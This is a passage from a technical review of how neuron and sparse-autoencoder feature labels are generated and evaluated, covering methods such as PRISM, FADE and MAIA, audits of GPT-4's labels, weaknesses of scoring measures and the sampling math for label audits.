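predicted activation = w₁ × P(dog) + w₂ × P(pet),

where each P is the probability that the concept is present in the picture. A label of this kind would score 1 in the example where the unit fires twice as strongly on cats.

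To find the concepts, the program first estimates which ones are present in each picture, using existing labels or the SigLIP model. It then fits the weights to the neuron's activations on all the pictures, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. Finally, it builds a short label by repeatedly adding the concept that most improves the prediction, stopping at ten concepts or when the next one improves it too little.

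Oikarinen and Weng chose to fit all activations because the strongest ones account for little of a neuron's effect. They switched off neurons in ResNet-50 one at a time and measured how much the network's predictions got better or worse on each picture. Of 50,000 pictures, the 15 that activate a neuron most account for 0.26 percent of its total effect, and the top tenth account for 31 percent.

Neuron 136 activates most strongly for snow, skis and sleds, but it also responds at lower levels to dogs and similar animals. Methods that look only at the strongest examples gave it labels about snow, and a person who saw the same examples would presumably have missed the animals too.

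On held-out images, the weighted labels had an average correlation of 0.38 with the activations of ResNet-50 neurons, compared with 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect, the best of the earlier methods. The ablation score rose from 0.02 to 0.07. Part of the improvement may come from choosing better concepts, since the weighted labels could contain ten concepts and the earlier methods' labels were single descriptions. A version of SigLIP also did the scoring, but the weighted labels still led when a model from another family did it.

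There is little human evidence about these longer labels. The Mechanical Turk study by Oikarinen and colleagues allowed only one concept per neuron.

### PRISM's five labels per unit

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) applies the idea of several labels per unit to language models. PRISM takes 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1 percent of a unit's activations. An algorithm sorts these by meaning into five clusters, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, labels each cluster from its 20 strongest excerpts. PRISM treats the unit as polysemantic if the five labels differ and as having one meaning if they are similar.

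OpenAI's release lists a neuron in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single meaning, but PRISM's labels for it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles.

To score a label, Gemini writes ten texts that fit it, which are compared with 1,000 control texts. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen text from the ten activates the unit more than a randomly chosen control text does. Each row of the table covers about 60 units. The earlier labels for GPT-2 XL are OpenAI's, and those for the other models come from a method that also considers a unit's effect on the output.

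| Units | Best of five PRISM labels | Average PRISM label | Earlier label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 SAE features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

PRISM's claim to be more accurate depends on the first column, where it has five tries and the earlier methods have one. Its average label is no better than the earlier labels. The researchers' own check shows how much the extra tries help: when they gave GPT-2 XL neurons labels that belonged to other neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65, about the same as OpenAI's single label for the right neuron. PRISM's 0.85 is clearly above that, so at least one of its five labels usually describes something real.

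The score can't show whether PRISM has found all of a unit's meanings. In the example with equal activations, "cats" alone would score about 0.98, because almost any text about cats activates the unit more than a typical control text. The average would fall if PRISM added a false second meaning, but not if it missed a real one.

PRISM can also miss a weaker meaning. If a unit fires twice as strongly on cats as on its other meaning, and cats appear in 1 percent of texts, the top 1 percent of activations contains only texts with cats, so PRISM would produce five labels about cats. Taking examples from lower activations didn't work well. When the examples came from the bottom quarter of the range, the best of five labels scored 0.69, little better than labels taken from other neurons.

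One of the researchers labeled the five clusters for each of six units without seeing Gemini's labels. The researcher also rated how varied each unit's meanings were, and these ratings correlated highly with PRISM's measure. For a neuron that responds to units of time, the researcher's labels and Gemini's were much the same. For a more polysemantic neuron, both sets of labels included special occasions and US presidents, but only the researcher's included "separation" and "encryption", and only Gemini's included "recollection" and "personal experiences".

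This suggests that people and models can differ about what a unit's meanings are even when they agree that it has several. But an algorithm had already sorted the examples, so the study doesn't test whether a person would notice the different meanings in a mixed list. It also involved only one person, who had helped develop the method.

Other systems revise their labels after testing them. *SAGE* (2025) uses a language-model agent that proposes several explanations for an SAE feature and refines them over several rounds of tests. *NeuronScope* (2026) breaks a neuron's examples into smaller patterns, clusters these, and uses the neuron's activations to improve the labels. Such tests can reveal that a proposed meaning is wrong, but a labeler will find a missing meaning only by thinking of a text that contains it.

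### How far sparse autoencoders help

Human raters found SAE features much clearer than neurons, but part of the improvement is easy to miss in top-activating examples alone. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tested how easily one unit's examples can be distinguished from other units' examples. On the strongest examples, neurons did about as well as the transcoder features that researchers use in circuit diagrams. On examples from the whole range of activations, neurons did noticeably worse, and their weaker examples formed several coherent groups.

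The five labels PRISM gave each unit were most alike for Gemma SAE features, which suggests that these features have fewer meanings than neurons. But PRISM's labels for SAE features scored lower than its labels for neurons, possibly in part because of how they were scored. The paper's formula counts a tie as a failure, and an SAE feature that is exactly zero on both texts produces a tie. This could explain why the labels for Gemma's features scored 0.43 on average, which is below chance.

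An SAE can also create polysemantic features if its settings are wrong. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) demonstrates this with five artificial features, two of which are present on average. An SAE that could use two features at a time recovered all five exactly. When the researchers limited the SAE to an average of 1.8, and one true feature tended to appear with the other four, the SAE mixed some of that feature into its versions of the others. *Feature Hedging* (2025) finds a similar fault when an SAE has too few features in total. Training then rewards it for reconstructing several related features roughly instead of one perfectly.

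Standard measures of SAE quality may not reveal such faults. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) tested whether SAEs separate the senses of a word, such as "bear" the animal and "bear" the verb. It found that SAEs designed to reconstruct activations better with fewer active features did not necessarily have features that each had a clearer single meaning.

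When an SAE mixes features because they often appear together, the mixture may be harder for a labeler to notice than one in a neuron. Cats and legal texts are obviously unrelated, but an SAE might combine contracts with companies. The strongest examples would probably contain both, so "business contracts" would seem like a good label to a person or a model. Finding the mixture would require testing the feature on contracts that involve no company and on text about companies that doesn't mention contracts.

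## What audits find that automated scores miss

Automated pipelines often use one language model to write a label and another to test it. If both tend to make the same mistakes, a wrong label can pass. Audits with harder tests have found many errors in labels that scored well. Some of these errors passed because the original tests were too easy, which can happen even with a perfect judge.

### Why shared mistakes go unnoticed

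Suppose a model labels 1,000 features and gets 200 wrong. A judge whose mistakes are independent of the labeler's accepts 90 percent of the correct labels and 20 percent of the wrong ones. It accepts 760 labels, of which 40 (5 percent) are wrong. Now suppose the judge makes the same mistake as the labeler on half of the wrong labels, and accepts 90 percent of those too. It accepts 830 labels, of which 110 (13 percent) are wrong. The acceptance rate rises from 76 to 83 percent because the judge misses more errors, so the same labels look better.

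Checking labels against real activations limits the problem, because the labeling and scoring models have no effect on when a unit fires. If the plural-noun feature is labeled "politics", a simulator will correctly predict that it fires on "senators" in a news story but will miss its activation on "carrots" in a recipe. The label will keep a high score only if the test contains few texts like the recipe.

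The risk is greater when a model also writes the test texts, because a model asked for texts about politics is unlikely to write a recipe. The risk is greatest when the test doesn't use activations at all, as when Meng and colleagues had a language model judge whether SAEVerbalizer's labels agreed with Neuronpedia's.

### GPT-4's most confident labels

Huang and colleagues audited 300 of the labels that GPT-4 wrote for OpenAI. They chose the 300 at random from the roughly 1,700 labels with a simulation score of at least 0.8, the top 0.6 percent.

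In the precision test, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put each into a sentence. The neuron should fire on all 20. In the recall test, GPT-3.5 looked at places in a large collection of text where the neuron fires and decided whether the words there fit the label.

Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. The F1 score, which combines the two, averaged 0.56, compared with 0 for labels paired with random neurons. The correlation between F1 and OpenAI's score was −0.1, so a higher OpenAI score did not indicate a better label within this group. But all 300 labels had OpenAI scores between 0.8 and 1, so these results can't establish whether a label with 0.8 is usually better than one with 0.2.

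Some errors are easy to understand. A neuron labeled "days of the week" also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and the days it missed did not follow "on". Another neuron was labeled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". When Huang and colleagues replaced the adjectives with their opposites, turning "a negligible impact" into "a drastic impact", the neuron fired about as strongly.

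GPT-3.5 did most of the judging, but people checked its work. They found over 95 percent of the sentences valid and removed the incorrect and ambiguous ones. Most of the mistakes involved spelling, because GPT-3.5 doesn't have direct access to the letters in a token, so a simple program handled those labels. People also read 100 labels with recall errors to find the causes. At least six of the neurons fired on opposites. Most of the others fired on words that were unrelated to the label but formed a coherent concept of their own, which suggests GPT-4 had described only one of several meanings.

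The audit used a strict threshold, counting any activation above zero as firing, so a label that correctly described a neuron's strong activations lost recall for missing faint ones. Some verdicts also depended on how GPT-3.5 interpreted the label, such as whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks. More than 30 percent of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to", which is similarly open to interpretation.

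### Swapping activations

Huang and colleagues also tested whether neurons carry the concepts in their labels through to the model's output. In their example, the model should complete "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. They record a neuron's activation on "The year after 2000 is" and substitute that value into the run about 2023. If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to 2001.

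They picked six common concepts, such as numbers, verbs and locations, which cover about 80,000 of the labeled neurons. They wrote two tasks for each concept, made sure GPT-2 XL could do them, and tested 256 pairs of prompts per task. They then swapped groups of neurons of increasing size, chosen by GPT-4's labels, at random, or by how closely a neuron's activation followed the concept's words in the test prompts.

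On most tasks, the neurons chosen by label did no better than random ones. Those chosen by labels about numbers did better than chance but far worse than neurons chosen by activation. In the first layer, the 20 percent of neurons that tracked the concept most closely accounted for 80 percent of the effect. That is still hundreds of neurons, and Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer as predicted.

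The labels could still be accurate despite these results, because a neuron can respond to exactly the words in its label and have little influence when the model spreads the concept over many neurons. Choosing neurons by activation also had an advantage, since it used the test prompts themselves. But someone who wanted to edit how GPT-2 XL handles locations would have gained almost nothing from GPT-4's labels.

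### Measures that barely register a wrong label

A measure can fail to detect a bad label even when the judge makes no mistakes. Oikarinen and colleagues showed this by testing 18 measures with existing, correct annotations in place of a model's judgments. In one test they made a correct label too broad by doubling the number of inputs it covers, and in the other they made it too narrow by removing a random half of its inputs. A measure passed if its score fell noticeably for more than 90 percent of units in every version of both tests. The table shows the results for real units.

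| Measure | Score fell when the label was too narrow | Score fell when the label was too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, all inputs | 99% | 100% |
| F1 score | 94% | 100% |
| Correlation, half top-activating and half random inputs | 88% | 60% |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% |
| Recall | 99% | 0% |
| Precision | 46% | 100% |
| Difference in average activation | 60% | 99% |

Only five measures passed. Those that failed include balanced accuracy, which EleutherAI's detection scores resemble, and the mix of top-activating and random inputs that OpenAI used.

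The main cause is that most units fire rarely. Suppose a unit fires on one input in 1,000, and someone widens its perfect label to cover twice as many inputs. Half the inputs that fit the label now don't activate the unit, so the F1 score falls from 1 to 0.67 and the correlation to 0.71. Balanced accuracy falls only to 0.9995, because the label still correctly excludes nearly all the inputs that don't activate the unit.

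Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the measures on neurons with known functions, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier, each of which stands for one class. They checked how reliably each measure ranked correct labels above incorrect ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Correlation over all inputs scored 0.88, and the version with top-activating and random inputs scored 0.66.

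Better test texts can help too. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) observe that SAE labels tend to be too broad and to ignore multiple meanings. They look for close negatives, sentences that resemble those that activate a feature but don't activate it. For the plural-noun feature labeled "politics", "the senator resigned" is a close negative. A few random texts would rarely include such a sentence, but a search for sentences similar to the activating ones would find it almost immediately.

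Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, apply the same principle to features that supposedly represent reasoning. They test whether such features respond only to surface cues that often accompany reasoning, both by injecting tokens into text and by having a language model look for counterexamples.

### Four scores instead of one

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives each label four scores, including clarity, responsiveness and purity, to show what is wrong with it. Clarity measures whether texts that a language model writes from the label activate the feature more than ordinary texts do. For responsiveness and purity, the language model rates whether ordinary texts express the labeled concept. Responsiveness measures whether texts with the concept activate the feature more than texts without it, and purity measures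 how far strong activations are limited to texts with the concept.

The fourth score, "faithfulness", measures whether changing the feature makes the model write about the concept:

faithfulness = (highest share of outputs with the concept − share with the feature off) ÷ (1 − share with the feature off).

If the concept appears in 10 percent of outputs with the feature off and in 40 percent at the most effective setting, faithfulness is 0.33.

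One feature fires on the expression "under someone's belt", but its label is just "belt". Responsiveness and purity are high because the label is close to the real concept, but clarity is low because a model asked to write about belts is unlikely to use that expression.

Puri and colleagues also scored existing labels for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The top 10% of labels by simulation score were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and were worse on purity. Choosing labels by simulation score would therefore have favored some labels that leave out much of what activates the neuron.

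The next table compares Neuronpedia's labels with new ones by Puri and colleagues for two SAEs of different sizes, both trained on Gemma 2 2B.

| Labels | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, 16,000 features | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| New, 16,000 features | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Neuronpedia, 65,000 features | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
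| New, 65,000 features | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

The new labels had an advantage because Puri and colleagues had used FADE to improve their prompts. The larger SAE scored lower with both sets of labels, possibly because its features are more specific and harder to describe.

The circularity argument also applies to FADE. GPT-4o mini wrote the texts and rated them, and Puri and colleagues checked its ratings against GPT-4o's, not people's. The two models agreed on 89 percent of texts, but on only 45 percent of those that GPT-4o rated a partial match. Llama 3.3 70B agreed with GPT-4o almost as often overall, so the ratings don't depend much on using OpenAI's models, but all three models could still misread a label in the same way.

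### One label for 101 features

A label can be accurate and still not identify a feature. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 SAE features that the researchers behind *Sparse Feature Circuits* had labeled by hand, and found only 235 different labels. About 82 percent of the features share their label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", belongs to 101 features across two models. (The totals are slightly uncertain, since the paper says it combined 470 and 277 features and removed one duplicate, which would leave 746.)

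McCann measures the ambiguity in bits. Identifying one feature out of 722 takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5 bits, and a label supplies 6.65 bits on average. The remaining 2.85 bits of uncertainty are equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely features.

Detection scores can't show whether a label also fits similar features, because they test each label against one feature at a time. McCann has proposed, but not yet run, a test that includes similar features. A judge would get one text that activates only the labeled feature and one that activates only a similar feature, and should rate the first as the better match for the label. A label that fits both features equally well would score about 0.5. With eight similar features and four pairs of texts for each, the test would take roughly 32 times as much compute as a detection score.

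Features can reasonably share a label. Models may represent plural nouns in several layers, and a circuit diagram shows which layer a feature is in. But the researchers wrote in their notes that some of the "plural nouns" features fire in algebra or in scientific contexts, which readers can't tell from the label alone.

Experts with detailed data on each feature wrote these labels, so human labeling doesn't prevent the problem. McCann expects models to do worse but did not measure this. The method counts only identical wording, so it would miss many cases where a model describes two features in different words with the same meaning.

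### MAIA's neurons with known answers

MAIA, the agent whose labels Mechanical Turk workers tested, looks at the 15 images that activate a neuron most. It then generates or edits images to test a hypothesis, and revises the hypothesis based on how the neuron responds. In 2024, its developers compared it with eight interpretability researchers who had the same tools. The researchers used the tools a median of seven times per neuron, and up to 39 times for difficult neurons.

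The comparison included 85 synthetic neurons with known answers. Each was an object detector set to respond to one concept, to either of two concepts (such as trains or instruments), or to one concept only when another was present (such as a dog with a leash). The researchers labeled a quarter of these neurons. Mechanical Turk workers then saw the right answer and two labels, and chose the label that matched the answer better.

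| Comparison | Share of choices for the first |
|---|---|
| MAIA against researchers | 53% |
| MAIA against MILAN, an earlier labeling model | 73% |
| Researchers against MILAN | 83% |

The workers slightly preferred MAIA's labels to the researchers', but the result is best read as a tie. The published margin of error is 0.1 percentage points, which would require nearly a million judgments. The sample was a quarter of 85 neurons, or about 21, and if each counts as one comparison, the margin is about 21 points. The researchers' labels also beat MILAN's by more than MAIA's did.

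GPT-4 used the labels for real neurons to propose images that should or shouldn't activate each one. The researchers' labels separated the two groups better in two of three networks, and the result was close in the third. This measure resembles the difference in average activation, which favors narrow labels.

MAIA's developers found that it still needed human supervision, because it sometimes looked for evidence to confirm its hypothesis or drew conclusions from a few images. MAIA ran on GPT-4V, and later agents may do better. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) adapts MAIA's tools for newer models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and *AnyBottle* (2026) gives a MAIA-style agent up to 25 rounds of experiments.

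### Checks that need no human labelers

Researchers can address the circularity argument without human labelers by planting known answers or intervening on the model, because neither a planted answer nor a change in the model's output depends on how a language model reads a label.

Tests with known answers are good at exposing faulty methods. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited the measures in SAEBench, a standard test suite, using synthetic SAEs among other checks, and concluded that two of them should not be used at their usual settings. But such tests can't show how often labels for real units are wrong. Synthetic units, such as those in SASC's test, usually have simpler meanings than real ones. The synthetic neurons in MAIA's test could respond only to things that an object detector can find, and their concepts came from human descriptions of real neurons.

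*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that random baselines are competitive with fully trained SAEs on four measures, so a good score on them is weak evidence that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

Interventions can show that a feature matters without showing that its label is right. In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera switches features off and tests whether the model depends on them. The method limits the expected share of false positives among the features that pass, even if researchers stop collecting data early. The plural-noun feature could pass whether its label was "plural nouns" or "politics".

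To test the label, someone has to predict its effect in advance. Huang and colleagues worked out which answer each swap should produce, so a program could check the result. Their test didn't depend on any model's judgment, but people had to invent the tasks. FADE avoids that work by letting the model write freely, but it needs another language model to judge whether the concept appears.

### Auditing a random sample of labels

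People don't need to check every label to estimate how many are wrong. If a random sample of n labels contains a share p of wrong ones, the 95 percent margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n).

With a sample of 400 labels, the margin of error is at most 4.9 percentage points, and 2.9 points if 10 percent of the labels are wrong. The total number of labels hardly affects the margin, so 400 would be enough for OpenAI's 307,200 labels or Neuronpedia's 50 million. But the sample must be random. Huang and colleagues sampled only from the highest-scoring labels, so their results don't describe OpenAI's labels as a whole.

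Raters' mistakes distort the estimate. Suppose 10 percent of the labels are wrong, and raters misjudge 13 percent of both right and wrong labels, which is the first estimate of how often Mechanical Turk workers misjudged pictures. They correctly reject 87 percent of the wrong labels and mistakenly reject 13 percent of the right ones:

0.10 × 0.87 + 0.90 × 0.13 = 0.204.

The audit therefore reports an error rate of about 20 percent, twice the true one. If the raters' error rate e is known, one can correct for it:

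true share = (reported share − e) ÷ (1 − 2e) = (0.204 − 0.13) ÷ 0.74 = 0.10.

The correction also widens the margin. The table includes the later estimate of 23 percent for the same workers.

| Raters' error rate | Reported share of wrong labels | Margin after correction, 400 labels | Labels needed for a margin of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 2.9 points | 139 |
| 13% | 20% | 5.3 points | 456 |
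| 23% | 28% | 8.2 points | 1,072 |

These margins assume that the raters' error rate is known exactly. To estimate it, auditors could mix in labels already known to be right or wrong. With 200 of these, they could estimate a 13 percent error rate only to within about 5 points, which would widen the margin for 400 labels from 5.3 to about 7 points. Judging a whole label is harder than judging one picture, so the real rate may be higher than 13 percent.

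The correction fails if the rater is a model that makes the same mistakes as the labeler. Suppose 20 percent of the labels are wrong, and the model rejects only 40 percent of those and 5 percent of the right ones. It then rejects 12 percent of all labels, and correcting for an assumed rater error rate of 13 percent gives an estimate just below zero, which is impossible. Auditors could measure the two rejection rates separately on labels already known to be right or wrong, but the wrong ones would have to be mistakes that a model really makes. A random wrong label, such as "Arabic script" for a feature about harbors, is too easy to reject.
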